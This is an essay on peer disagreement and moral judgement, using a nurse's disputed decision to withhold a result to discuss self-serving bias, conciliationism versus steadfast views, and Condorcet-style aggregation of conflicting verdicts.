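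Judges still differ in real cases. TRAC, a research organisation that collects American government records, compared judges who sat in the same courthouse. In half of the courthouses, the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, although in seven of the 159 courthouses they matched exactly. The judges' cases were not identical, so some of the differences may have had good reasons. Two judges can also have the same median but disagree about nearly every defendant, if one is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs and the other is the opposite.

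### Judging one's own choice

Unlike the sentencing judges, who were judging strangers, the nurse is judging herself. *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested how much this matters. Each participant had to divide two tasks with the next participant. One was a short, easy survey and the other was a long series of mathematical and spatial problems. Participants could let a computer assign the tasks at random, which they were told some people considered the fairest way, or take the task they preferred. Ninety-three per cent took the easy one.

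In an experiment by two psychologists at Northeastern University, people who had made a selfish choice rated how fairly they had acted. Another group watched somebody else, who was secretly working for the experimenters, make the same choice and rated how fair it was. People rated the choice as fairer when they had made it themselves. But this gap disappeared when people had to keep seven digits in mind while answering, the university reported.

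People rated the same act differently depending on who had done it, which is inconsistent whatever the correct rating is. We can't tell from the ratings how unfair the act was, so people may have excused themselves too easily or been too hard on the other person.

Schwitzgebel contrasts two explanations of the gap. People might automatically see whatever they do as acceptable and find reasons afterwards, or they might at first see their own act as they would see anyone else's and have to work to excuse it. He thinks the experiment supports the second explanation, because people who are busy remembering digits have less attention for making excuses. If he is right, the nurse may become more lenient towards herself the longer she thinks about her act. Schwitzgebel suspects that moral reflection sometimes improves people's behaviour and sometimes only gives them better rationalisations.

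Later results are mixed. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated a related experiment, published by Valdesolo and DeSteno in 2007, in which people were more forgiving of a selfish choice by a member of their own group than by an outsider. The replication tested 610 Americans in arbitrary groups and 606 Democrats and Republicans. It did not reproduce the original findings, though it found some favouritism in the arbitrary groups and some hostility to the other side in the political ones. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as a failure in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*. The replication did not test the mental-load result, but it is a reason to be careful with a small literature by the same researchers.

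*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) describes a more direct test of mental load. In the first of its three studies, 150 Chinese students judged imagined wrongs, some committed by themselves and some by other people, while remembering a string of characters. On average, students with an easy string rated their own wrongs 0.50 points more leniently than other people's. For students with a difficult string, such as "f594jn8", the gap was 0.03 points.

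A third group first did a tiring task, naming the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. Their gap was 1.01 points, about twice the first group's. So busy people and tired people may err in different ways. When the researchers put some students in a bad mood in a second study, both the difficult string and the tiring task *increased* the gap.

These effects are very large for a fairly mild intervention. Students given the difficult string rated its interference with their reading at only 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the easy string. In 2016, a collaboration of more than twenty laboratories found almost no sign that an earlier tiring task weakens self-control, which casts doubt on the explanation for the third group's result. The findings should be independently confirmed before anyone relies on them. If they are correct, the nurse can't assume that a busy night protected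 her from favouring herself, because she was also tired and dreading the conversation.

Some people may even be biased against themselves. Weiss and Burgmer (2021) question how common moral hypocrisy is, since people often cooperate spontaneously and care a good deal about fairness. They define "hypercrisy" as judging oneself more harshly than people one is close to. If a conscientious nurse did this, her approval of her own act might be better evidence than her colleagues suppose.

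### Order effects and moral superiority

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether experts in moral reasoning are less sensitive than other people to irrelevant features. They asked professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public about pairs of well-known dilemmas. In one dilemma, somebody can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. In another, somebody can save them by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. People who read about pushing first were more likely to treat the two acts as equally bad or equally acceptable.

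The order of the stories is irrelevant to whether it is right to throw a switch, but it influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everybody else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second paper in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to think carefully before answering and to consider how they would judge variations of the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics or said that they already had a stable opinion about the issue.

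These experiments give some indirect evidence about how steady one person's judgements are. Each participant saw the stories in only one order, so we can't identify anyone who would have changed their answer. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, some participants would have answered differently had they seen the other order. In experiments on choice blindness, some people have even defended moral answers that they never gave. Most judgements stay the same when the order changes, however, and philosophers are less familiar with trolley dilemmas than nurses are with patients' questions.

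People also tend to think well of their own moral character. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on moral traits, such as honesty, and on competence and sociability. Rating yourself above average can be reasonable, since you know more about yourself than about a typical stranger, so they tried to separate the reasonable part of the gap from the irrational part. They found that almost everyone irrationally inflated their moral qualities, and inflated them more than their other qualities.

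Their method relies on assumptions about how much a person can reasonably infer about others from herself, and they measured beliefs about character rather than verdicts on cases. Still, if nearly everyone thinks they are unusually moral, the nurse would probably think so whether or not she was a good judge. Her belief is therefore almost no evidence that she judges well (its likelihood ratio is about 1), and the same is true for each of her colleagues.

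### Confidence and popular answers

The nurse's confidence may not be a better guide. Koriat (2008) tested people on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. On most questions, the majority chose the correct answer and people were more confident when they were right, but on questions that most people got wrong, they were more confident when they were wrong. For example, someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may well be more confident than someone who correctly picks Canberra. Koriat concluded that confidence rises with the number of people who give an answer, so it is a guide to the truth only when most people are right.

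The participants answered alone, so they weren't simply following the crowd. Koriat proposes that a person answering a question recalls a few considerations from a stock that most people share. The more these favour the same answer, the more confident she feels. If most of the shared considerations favour the wrong answer, most people will choose it and feel sure of it.

Koriat and his colleagues later found a similar pattern in people's social attitudes and beliefs. Questions about these resemble R more closely than geography questions do, because they often have no agreed answer to check against. But applying two accepted rules to a frightened patient is different from agreeing with a general statement, and it remains uncertain whether the pattern holds in such cases.

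If confidence tracks how widely a judgement is shared, the colleagues' confidence adds little evidence beyond their agreement. Three people who draw on the same considerations will tend to reach the same verdict and feel sure of it, whether or not it is correct. The nurse's confidence would suggest that many people would share her view, which supports it only if people are generally good at judging such questions.

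### Who should be more worried?

The sentencing studies suggest that competent, sincere people disagree so often that the nurse can't infer from one colleague's dissent that either of them has been careless. They also make it hard for anyone on the ward to claim that long experience puts their verdict beyond doubt. But the studies of leniency seem to cast doubt only on the nurse's judgement, since she is the one judging her own act.

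Some invented numbers show why they may count against her colleagues too. Suppose that when each of the four judges acts that involve none of them, they approve of 80 per cent of right acts and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the act being right, and disapproval a ratio of 4 against. Now suppose the nurse approves of 90 per cent of her own right acts and 40 per cent of her own wrong ones. The ratio for her approval falls to 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25.

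But the gap that Valdesolo and DeSteno found could equally come from harshness towards other people. If the colleagues disapprove of 90 per cent of the nurse's wrong acts and 40 per cent of her right ones, each colleague's disapproval is only 2.25 times as likely when she is wrong as when she is right. To learn which explanation is closer to the truth, they would need to know how each of them judges the same act when somebody else has done it, and how often those judgements are correct.

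## How far should an agent yield to an equally qualified critic?

The nurse can't tell from dissent alone who has made the mistake, but she still has to decide how confident to be of R. The simplest case has only one critic. Suppose that before tonight she considered one of the three colleagues her equal. He knows the patient as well as she does, and when they have disagreed about other patients, each has had to back down about half the time. Tonight she is 80 per cent confident of R and he is 20 per cent confident. They have compared notes, and neither has missed a fact that the other knows.

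The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that someone should be neutral between her own judgement and another person's if she finds that they directly conflict and has "no more reason to suspect error in the other mind" than in her own. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes this condition from Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*. The nurse may therefore keep her confidence if she has more reason to suspect her colleague than herself, but it is hard to say what counts as such a reason. She would like to say that he must have gone wrong because R is true and he denies it.

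### Two diners and a bill

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* describes two friends who split a restaurant bill. They agree to add a 20 per cent tip and round up to the nearest dollar, and each works out the share in his head. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have settled disagreements with a calculator, each has been right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident of $43 and hardly favour it over $45. Even his opponents usually agree about this case.

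The same reasoning seems to apply on the ward:

1. The colleague is the nurse's peer. When they disagree about a case like this, he is as likely to be right as she is.
2. In judging how likely he is to be wrong this time, she may not rely on the reasoning that he disputes.
3. Without that reasoning, she has nothing to show that he is more likely to be wrong than she is.
4. So she should think that they are equally likely to be wrong.
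5. So her confidence in R should move to the middle, from 80 per cent to about 50.

Conciliationists accept some version of this argument. Anyone who defends a steadfast view has to find a fault in it.

### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Christensen defends Independence, the rule against relying on the disputed reasoning, by arguing that without it anyone could dismiss any critic. The nurse could say, "He thinks I deceived the patient. But I didn't, so he is wrong about this one, however good he usually is." A person who knows nothing about medicine could dismiss a whole conference of doctors in the same way.

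Under Independence, the nurse may consider her colleague's record, how long he has been awake, and whether he was on the telephone while she explained what happened, but she may not count his verdict on R against him.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for the same restriction with a horse race. Two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch a race, and one is confident that Horse A won while the other is equally confident that Horse B did. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that she was right. She would then have some evidence that she was the better judge, since she had probably got this race right and her friend had got it wrong. If they disagreed about a hundred races, she would expect to have been right about seventy of them and would be almost certain that she was the better judge. Elga considers it absurd for her to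 reach this conclusion without hearing any official results, even if she really has judged the races better. This is the same bootstrapping that allows a bad judge to rate her own record highly, except that here the first friend also rates the other's record.

Elga uses the argument against two rivals to his own position. On the *extra weight view*, a person may favour her own assessment because it is hers. On the *right-reasons view*, a person who has assessed the evidence correctly may stick to her conclusion. Elga thinks that on either view, someone could come to regard herself as a better judge than her friend just by counting their disagreements.

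Elga's *equal weight view* doesn't always lead to an even split. Suppose you learn that an advisor disagrees with you. Elga asks how likely you would have thought you were to be right in a disagreement with that advisor in these circumstances, before you had reasoned about the question. You should now be that confident that you are right. If you knew that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might have expected to be right in 80 per cent of your hot-weather disagreements. So if you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80 per cent confident that you are right.

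The circumstances can include how strange the other answer seems. If you think your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says it is $280, you may favour your own answer, because you would have expected to be right whenever his answer struck you as insane. But if he finds your answer equally insane, and he has been right in half of your past disagreements of that sort, you should again consider the two of you equally likely to be right. The nurse can't use this exception because, although she thinks her colleague is too strict and he thinks she is too lax, neither finds the other's verdict crazy.

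### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, agrees with Elga about the horse race but thinks the equal weight view is false. He imagines two peers who share a body of evidence that makes some claim 20 per cent likely. One of them sees this and is 20 per cent confident. The other badly overrates the evidence and is 80 per cent confident. According to the equal weight view, both should move to 50 per cent. Kelly agrees that the second should come down a long way, and he allows that the first may have to come up a little. But he finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them had a reasonable opinion. They still have all their original evidence after they meet, and he can't see why it should stop making any difference.

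In another of his cases, the evidence makes a claim 30 per cent likely, but one peer is 70 per cent confident of it and the other 90. They meet and settle on the average, 80. If the equal weight view makes 80 per cent the reasonable figure, two people who have both misjudged the evidence can acquire a reasonable belief just by averaging their mistaken estimates. The same could happen with two nurses who are both too ready to keep things from patients.

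Christensen replies that conciliationism concerns how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Someone can respond to that correctly and still have an unreasonable belief because she responded badly to her other evidence. The nurses on their coffee break ought to have considered what the patients told them more carefully, and conciliationism does not excuse them.

This reply leads to a puzzle, which Christensen credits to Kelly. After the peers in the first case have split the difference, they have the same evidence, know the same facts about who believed what, and are both 50 per cent confident. It seems odd to call one reasonable and the other unreasonable.

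Christensen answers that a single fact can be different evidence for different people. His example is a trial of a drug that impairs reasoning. The pilot's case works the same way, because her altitude gives only her a reason to doubt her calculation. Similarly, you can check your reasoning against a peer's opinion but not against your own. For the peer who reasoned well, the original evidence supports 20 per cent, and her critic's dissent gives her reason to move up towards 50. For the peer who reasoned badly, the original evidence and his critic's dissent are both reasons to move down towards 20, so he should not have stopped at 50.

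So Christensen and Kelly agree that the person who reasoned badly should move further, but they disagree about how far the person who reasoned well should move. Christensen thinks it is roughly correct for her to move to 50, while Kelly would let her stop somewhere between 20 and 50.

Kelly doesn't think an agent may ignore an equally qualified critic altogether. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that her proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues one by one, and each independently judges it unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. If their combined verdicts should shake her confidence, the first should have shaken it a little, because otherwise she could have left each office as confident as when she went in. She has reasoned perfectly, but she can't see this as clearly as an all-knowing observer would.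 In earlier work, Kelly doubted that a peer's opinion could matter in this way to someone who already had all the peer's evidence, but he notes that he has changed his mind.

He calls his position the *Total Evidence View*. What a person should believe depends on both the first-order and the higher-order evidence, and neither always counts for more. A sound proof is about as strong as evidence can be, so one colleague's failure to appreciate it doesn't cancel it. A glimpse of a close finish is much weaker evidence, which may be why someone else's equally good glimpse is enough to cancel it.

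The nurse's reasons for R lie somewhere between the two. She can state them and her colleague can follow them, but she cannot offer him any further support for her judgement that a night of terror is worse than a few hours of silence.

Even conciliationists don't think people should always move to a point between their two opinions. Christensen supposes that he is 92 per cent confident of something, after allowing for his tendency to make mistakes, and learns that a peer who reasoned separately is 91 per cent confident. He should probably then become more than 92 per cent confident, because her agreement makes it less likely that he made a mistake. Kelly adds that if the same evidence can reasonably support slightly different levels of confidence, two people at slightly different levels need not move at all. He thinks a defender of equal weight must therefore deny that evidence can support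 different levels, which is a strong claim. Neither point helps the nurse much, since she and her colleague are far apart and on opposite sides.

### Moving more than halfway

The philosopher Eric Wiland argues that self-serving bias can require someone to move more than halfway towards a critic. For example, suppose the nurse sets her reasoning aside and starts from even odds. On the earlier invented figures, her lenient approval of her own act multiplies the odds of R by 2.25, and a fair colleague's disapproval divides them by 4. That leaves odds of about 0.56 to 1, or a probability of 36 per cent.

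Elga could accept this result. If the nurse goes easy on herself, her colleague is a better judge than she is of what she did, so he is not her peer on that question. He may still be no better a judge in general, and she would be a better judge than he is of what he did.

If the colleague is too harsh on her, and his disapproval also has a ratio of only 2.25, the two verdicts cancel out and she is back at 50 per cent. She can't settle this by asking herself whether she has been lenient, since a lenient judge would probably say no.

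### Do shared rules make people peers?

Critics of the equal weight view complain that it would leave people with no convictions. On almost any political or ethical question, some friends who seem as thoughtful and well informed as you disagree with you. It looks as if the view would require you to suspend judgement on nearly everything.

Elga replies that in such disputes you usually don't count your opponents as peers. If you and a friend disagree about 5,243,324 × 922, you can set that calculation aside and still judge how good she is at arithmetic from her training and past results. Ann and Beth, by contrast, are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks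 Beth is wrong about most of these, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it.

One might object that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those too. If Ann set all these questions aside, she could no longer mark Beth down for her answers. Elga replies that there would then be no definite fact about what Ann thinks of Beth's moral judgement. Ann may still admire Beth's mathematics, but Ann's own ethical outlook bears on whether good mathematicians make good moral judges. So the equal weight view wouldn't settle whether Ann should yield to Beth.

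The nurse can't say this about her colleague. They accept the same two rules and agree about most cases on the ward, so she can set R aside and still have plenty to judge him by. Elga concedes that if Ann and Beth agreed about most of politics and disagreed only about abortion and a few related questions, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer and give her view significant weight.

In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, Vavova (2014) compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. The first agrees with you about every other moral question, the second disagrees about a great many of them, and the third, a homicidal sociopath called Clarisse, disagrees about all of them. The first should trouble you most, because the more moral views you share with a critic, the better you can judge her reliability without relying on the point in dispute. You share none with Clarisse,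 so you have no reason to think her a peer.

So disagreement is more worrying when the critic shares the agent's rules. The nurse could dismiss an objection from a visitor who thought that nurses should never tell patients anything, but she has to take it seriously from someone who would have handled the last fifty patients just as she did.

Mogensen, in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, doubts that shared moral views count so strongly in a critic's favour. If the nurse rates her colleague highly only because he tends to agree with her, his disagreement seems to give her a reason to rate him lower. Mogensen also imagines two people whose moral views match on everything except one question, which they cannot settle. They might conclude that a good record on other questions doesn't predict who will be right about this one. The nurse could conclude the same about R, perhaps because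 it is the first case at night with no doctor on the ward.

Neither point gives her an advantage. Her colleague can trust her judgement less for disagreeing with him, just as she can trust his less. If their records don't predict who is right about R, hers doesn't either. But Mogensen's first point does limit what their agreement can show. Agreeing on fifty cases is good evidence that they judge alike, and are therefore roughly equals, but much weaker evidence that either of them judges well.

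Two people can also accept the same wording of a rule without sharing a moral outlook. If the nurse and her colleague turn out to disagree about what the truth rule is for, they probably disagree about many cases that haven't come up. They would then have more disputed questions to set aside, and Elga's reply to the critics would begin to apply.

### McGrath's sceptical argument

Sarah McGrath, whose argument Sherman presents in order to answer it, thinks that Sidgwick's condition threatens much of what people believe about morality. She claims that on hotly disputed moral questions we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of error than ourselves, so our beliefs on those questions are not knowledge. People also argue in public about evolution and global warming, but we can find out what the experts on those subjects think. McGrath holds that nobody can at present identify the moral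 experts, because there is no independent and uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right. Philosophers have studied the arguments for centuries and still disagree, and so do the people different cultures admire as wise.

Sherman points out that if everyone's moral judgement were equally credible, people would have to side with large majorities. He doubts that human cloning is inherently wrong, but in a Gallup poll a large majority of Americans called it wrong. If their judgement were as credible as his, he would have to give up his tentative opinion and become highly confident of the opposite.

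McGrath makes an exception for the campaigners against slavery. She accepts that they had good reason to trust their own judgement over their opponents', because the money in the slave trade was likely to distort their opponents' thinking. Sherman looks for similar advantages in present-day disputes, such as those over women's equality and same-sex marriage. He proposes that one side may claim an advantage if three conditions hold: most people with a view on the matter agree that it is an advantage, those who lack it would have to admit that they do if they thought about it, and something explains why they haven't noticed. For example, a person who refuses to consider that she might be wrong will keep any mistakes she has, and most people recognise this fault in their opponents. He also thinks that people tend to resist new moral ideas merely because they are new.

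Sherman admits he has no hard evidence that his opponents have these faults more often than his allies. He has looked for comparable faults in himself and found none, but such faults are hard to detect in oneself. So he treats his explanation as a hypothesis to test. He wonders, for instance, whether people oppose physician-assisted suicide because they dislike thinking about their own deaths. If so, people who have had to face death should be more likely to approve of the practice.

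Vavova focuses instead on the burden of proof. One principle would require you to revise your belief unless you have good independent reason to think that you are *more* reliable than your critic. Another would require it only if you have good independent reason to think that the critic is *at least as* reliable as you. She argues for the second, because the first leads to much wider scepticism. If a woman named Zelda disagreed with you about everything, you could have no independent reason to think yourself more reliable than her, because she would dispute every reason you gave. The first principle would therefore require you to give up all your beliefs, including that snow is white. Vavova accepts that conciliationism leads to doubt about some difficult moral questions, such as whether the death penalty is ever justified, but she thinks people ought to have doubts about those anyway.

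Vavova's principle is a good answer to McGrath about strangers. We know very little about how reliably most people judge moral questions, and not knowing whether someone is better or worse than you isn't evidence that she is your equal. But the principle doesn't exempt the nurse, because she has worked beside her colleague for years and has the independent reason Vavova asks for.

Sherman's strategy is more useful on the ward because she has to look for a specific fault in her colleague, one she could describe to him and he would have to recognise as a fault. Perhaps, for example, he has never been willing to discuss an exception to the truth rule. But he may look for faults in her too, and he could suggest an obvious one, that she is judging her own action.

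### Trusting one's own intuitions

Suppose the nurse and her colleague work through the facts, the wording of the rules and their purposes, and still disagree. A night of terror simply seems worse to her than a few hours of false belief, while the false belief seems worse to him. Philosophers call a verdict an *intuition* when it seems true to someone without being the conclusion of any reasoning.

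Ralph Wedgwood thinks that people may fundamentally trust their own moral intuitions. As Mogensen explains his view, the nurse may form moral beliefs directly from her present intuitions, without first having evidence that they are reliable. She can't trust her colleague's intuition in the same way, because it isn't in her mind. She can only learn that he has it, and infer something from that if she has reason to think his intuitions are reliable. So she can trust her own intuition more than his without claiming to be more important or a better judge.

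Mogensen objects that Wedgwood's view would also allow people to ignore their own past intuitions. He imagines reading a variant of the trolley problem and having the intuition that it is permissible to turn the trolley. After a cigarette break, he rereads the case with equal care and has the intuition that turning it is wrong. He knows of nothing that makes either intuition more reliable. It seems that he should suspend judgement, but Wedgwood's view would let him always go with the latest intuition.

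Wedgwood thinks his view gives the right answers about his own intuitions at other times. If he learned that he would one day find it admirable for the police to torture suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to deteriorate. Mogensen agrees that he should, but thinks Wedgwood can reach this conclusion without relying on his present view of torture. Wedgwood knows a great deal about his present state of mind and nothing about what will have happened to him by then, so he has reason to suspect that his future intuition will be the faulty one. In the trolley case, he knows that he only smoked a cigarette between the two intuitions, so he has no similar reason to suspect the later one.

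If a person should trust her own intuitions equally whenever she has them, why shouldn't she trust other people's just as much? Mogensen argues that the mere fact that an intuition is *hers* can't matter so much. In an example he borrows from Derek Parfit, surgeons divide a woman's brain and transplant the halves into two different bodies. On one common account of personal identity, she survives if only one transplant succeeds, but if both succeed, neither of the resulting people is her. Suppose she knows that the person who receives the left half will have the intuition that it is permissible to turn the trolley. If only her own intuitions deserved this basic trust, that would give her a reason to think it permissible if the other transplant failed, but not if it succeeded. Mogensen finds this bizarre, because what happens to the other half of her brain is irrelevant to whether turning the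 trolley is permissible.

Somebmight say that your reason to trust another person depends on psychological connection with them rather than identity. Mogensen replies that believing what people tell you also connects your mind with theirs. A gullible listener would then gain more reason to trust a speaker just by believing more of what she said.

He concludes that, other things being equal, learning that someone else has a moral intuition gives you as strong an initial reason to believe it as having it yourself does. When two people's intuitions conflict and neither can find a fault in the other, both should suspend judgement.

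The cigarette example is the most convincing part of this argument. The brain example depends on the reader sharing Mogensen's sense that the result is bizarre, and someone who already gives her own perspective a special place might not. But even if Wedgwood is right, the nurse doesn't gain much, because she has independent evidence that her colleague's moral judgement is about as good as hers. Wedgwood could still allow her to use her own intuition in assessing that evidence, but Independence rules this out.

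### Taking someone else's word

Many people feel uneasy about someone who believes an act is wrong only because somebody told her so. If a patient asked the nurse why he could have his result now but not last night, "My colleague thinks I was wrong" would be a poor answer. Mogensen mentions Alison Hills, who argues that other people's word generally counts for less on moral questions, and that a moral disagreement need not make us suspend judgement even when a similar disagreement about something else would.

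Whether such doubts about moral deference, which the philosopher James Fritz discusses, justify standing firm depends on how the nurse would yield. If she came to believe that R is false because her colleague said so, she would be deferring to him. If her confidence in R fell from 80 per cent to 50, she would only have become less sure of her own belief, not adopted his, since he is 20 per cent confident. Similarly, the pilot who learns that she may be short of oxygen becomes less sure how much fuel she has, but she isn't deferring to her altimeter about the fuel.

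So even if it is wrong to hold moral beliefs on someone else's authority, the nurse can't conclude that she should stay as confident as before when her colleague disagrees. At most, doubts about relying on his authority could count in favour of stopping at the middle rather than going down to 36 per cent, if she had no reason of her own to think that R was false. They also give her a good reason to ask him for his argument, because if she saw for herself what was wrong with her answer to the patient, she would no longer be relying on his word.

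### What the nurse should believe about R

The table shows how confident the nurse would end up under each view if she starts at 80 per cent, her colleague starts at 20, and one of them has read their shared reasons correctly.

| View | The nurse's new confidence in R |
|---|---|
| Equal weight, as Elga defines it | About 50 per cent |
| Equal weight, if she is lenient with herself and he is fair | Below 50 per cent, or 36 on the invented figures |
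| Extra weight for one's own opinion | Between 50 and 80 per cent |
| Right reasons | 80 per cent if she read the reasons correctly, 20 if he did |
| Total evidence, as Kelly defines it | Between 50 and 80 per cent if she read the reasons correctly, between 20 and 50 if he did |
| Wedgwood's self-trust | Possibly still near 80 per cent, if the dispute comes down to intuition |
| Equal trust in others' intuitions, as Mogensen defends it | About 50 per cent, if the dispute comes down to intuition |

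To apply the right-reasons view or Kelly's view, the nurse would have to know who read the reasons correctly, which is what she and her colleague are arguing about. Suppose that on Kelly's view she should be 65 per cent confident in R if she read them correctly and 35 per cent confident if he did. If she thinks these possibilities equally likely, she averages them and gets 50 per cent, the same as on the equal weight view. Kelly could reply that if her reasons support R, she can partly see that they do, so she needn't treat the possibilities as equally likely. That reply is fair for a mathematician with a proof but weaker for the nurse, because her case for R depends on how she weighs fear against honesty, and her colleague fully understands her weighing and rejects it.

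She should therefore lower her confidence to about 50 per cent, and perhaps a little further, since she is judging her own act. This holds only while their two verdicts and similar records are all she and her colleague have to go on. If he admits that he missed half of what the patient said, or if the patient says in the morning that he knew there was bad news, she has new evidence and may become more confident again.

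Her colleague should move too. He has the same reasons to regard her as a peer, so he should come up from 20 per cent to near 50, unless he has good reason to think she is making excuses for herself. If she tells him she is no longer sure about R, he may mistakenly take it as a sign that he was right all along. But she became less sure only because he disagreed with her, so treating her doubt as further evidence against R would count his own opinion twice.

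## How should several conflicting judgements be combined?

The nurse has three critics and has so far weighed the judgement of only one. Suppose their past cases show that she is right about acts like this one 80 per cent of the time and each colleague 70 per cent. Suppose also that all four recognise right acts as reliably as wrong ones, and leave aside for now that she is judging herself. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. A colleague condemns 30 per cent of right acts and 70 per cent of wrong ones, so his disapproval has a ratio of 3/7.

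If she starts at even odds on R, and the four make their mistakes independently, she can multiply:

odds of R = 4 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 ≈ 0.31

That is a probability of 24 per cent, so she is probably wrong. But suppose only one colleague thought about the case and the other two repeated what he said. She has heard only one independent opinion besides her own, so the odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.71. That is a probability of 63 per cent, so she is probably right, even though she hears the same three objections.

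Multiplying could take her to 24 per cent, which may seem odd when a colleague going only by his own verdict would give R 30 per cent. Averaging the four figures would give 42.5 per cent. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend multiplying as a useful shortcut, though they don't claim that it always gives a reasonable answer. They object that averaging can't produce a figure beyond the most extreme opinion in the group, even though separate opinions can reinforce one another. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. That is a problem on the ward, where the four have mostly the same evidence. If the chart's note about the patient's fragile state belongs to somebody else, it may mislead all of them.

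### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known result about combining verdicts in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Then, among groups with an odd number of members, which avoids ties, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

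If each member of a group has a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, then as the group grows, the share who are right is likely to get closer to 70 per cent and less likely to fall below half. The majority is right 78 per cent of the time in a group of three and 84 per cent of the time in a group of five.

Shapley and Grofman (1984) point out in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that the theorem's conclusion reverses when each member is right less than half the time, so the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group. If each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of three judges is right only 35 per cent of the time, and that of 101 judges about 2 per cent. If the nurse's colleagues were this unreliable, she should find their unanimous disapproval reassuring, but she could not know that they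 were unreliable just from hearing them agree.

The independence condition is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but the encyclopedia points out that their votes can still have common causes, such as the same witness, the same concepts or a hot courtroom. Suppose one tutor taught all three colleagues to misread one kind of case, which makes up a fifth of the cases they meet. They are each right 10 per cent of the time in those cases and 85 per cent of the time in the rest, which is still 70 per cent overall. Even if they have never discussed R, their combined disapproval has a ratio of about 0.30, compared with 0.08 for three independent critics. The nurse's confidence would be 55 per cent instead of 24.

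Adding more of the tutor's pupils would hardly help. The majority would still be right only about four times in five, because nearly all the pupils would be wrong together the rest of the time. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem that allows for this, in which the circumstances that members share limit the accuracy of even a huge group. This version's conditions are more plausible than Condorcet's, and under them a majority of any size can still be wrong.

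According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the standard mathematical approach to modelling direct influence between voters is to add an "opinion leader" who sways how the others vote. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises work by Krishna Ladha, who found that a majority can still do better than a single voter when votes are correlated, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation grows.

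Errors can also be linked in a way that makes unanimous agreement suspicious. Shapley and Grofman imagine three judges, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right with fairly high probability. If only two of the three agree, they are probably right, but if all three agree, they must be wrong.

### How much weight each judge should have

When judges differ in ability, one person, one vote is usually not the most accurate rule. Shapley and Grofman prove that if the judges are independent and the two options start out equally likely, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a judge who is right with probability *p* has a weight proportional to

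log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

This is the multiplication from the start of the section in another form. Each verdict multiplies or divides the odds by *p* / (1 − *p*), and taking logarithms turns multiplying and dividing into adding and subtracting. The table gives the weights as natural logarithms.

| How often the judge is right | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 0.43 | −0.85 |
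| 50 per cent | 1 | 0 |
| 70 per cent | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 80 per cent | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99 per cent | 99 | 4.60 |

A judge who is right only half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so her vote counts for the other side. The nurse outweighs any one colleague, but two independent colleagues have a combined weight of 1.69, which is more than hers.

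In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members of a committee are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. If one of the two stronger members decides alone, the committee is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, because the three weaker members can outvote the two stronger ones. The weighted vote does best, at 92.7 per cent, because the two stronger members decide whenever they agree and the other three decide only when those two disagree. When some members influence one another, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping them into blocs and treating each bloc as a single judge with its own accuracy.

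All this requires knowing how often each person is right. For exam questions or the price of gold, we can check people's past answers against a record, but nobody has an agreed list of right and wrong acts on the ward. Shapley and Grofman offer two substitutes. One is to define the correct answer as whatever the majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose. That would make it impossible for most people to be wrong about R, and whether they are wrong is one of the things the nurse wants to find out. The other is to have the judges rate one another and combine the ratings, but three people with the same tutor would probably rate one another highly whether or not they were right.

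The result depends heavily on these unknown figures. If each colleague is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 70, the nurse's chance of being right rises from 24 per cent to 54. The even starting odds are also an assumption. If four out of five such acts on the ward are right, she should start at 4 to 1, and her chance after hearing three independent critics, each right 70 per cent of the time, is then 56 per cent.

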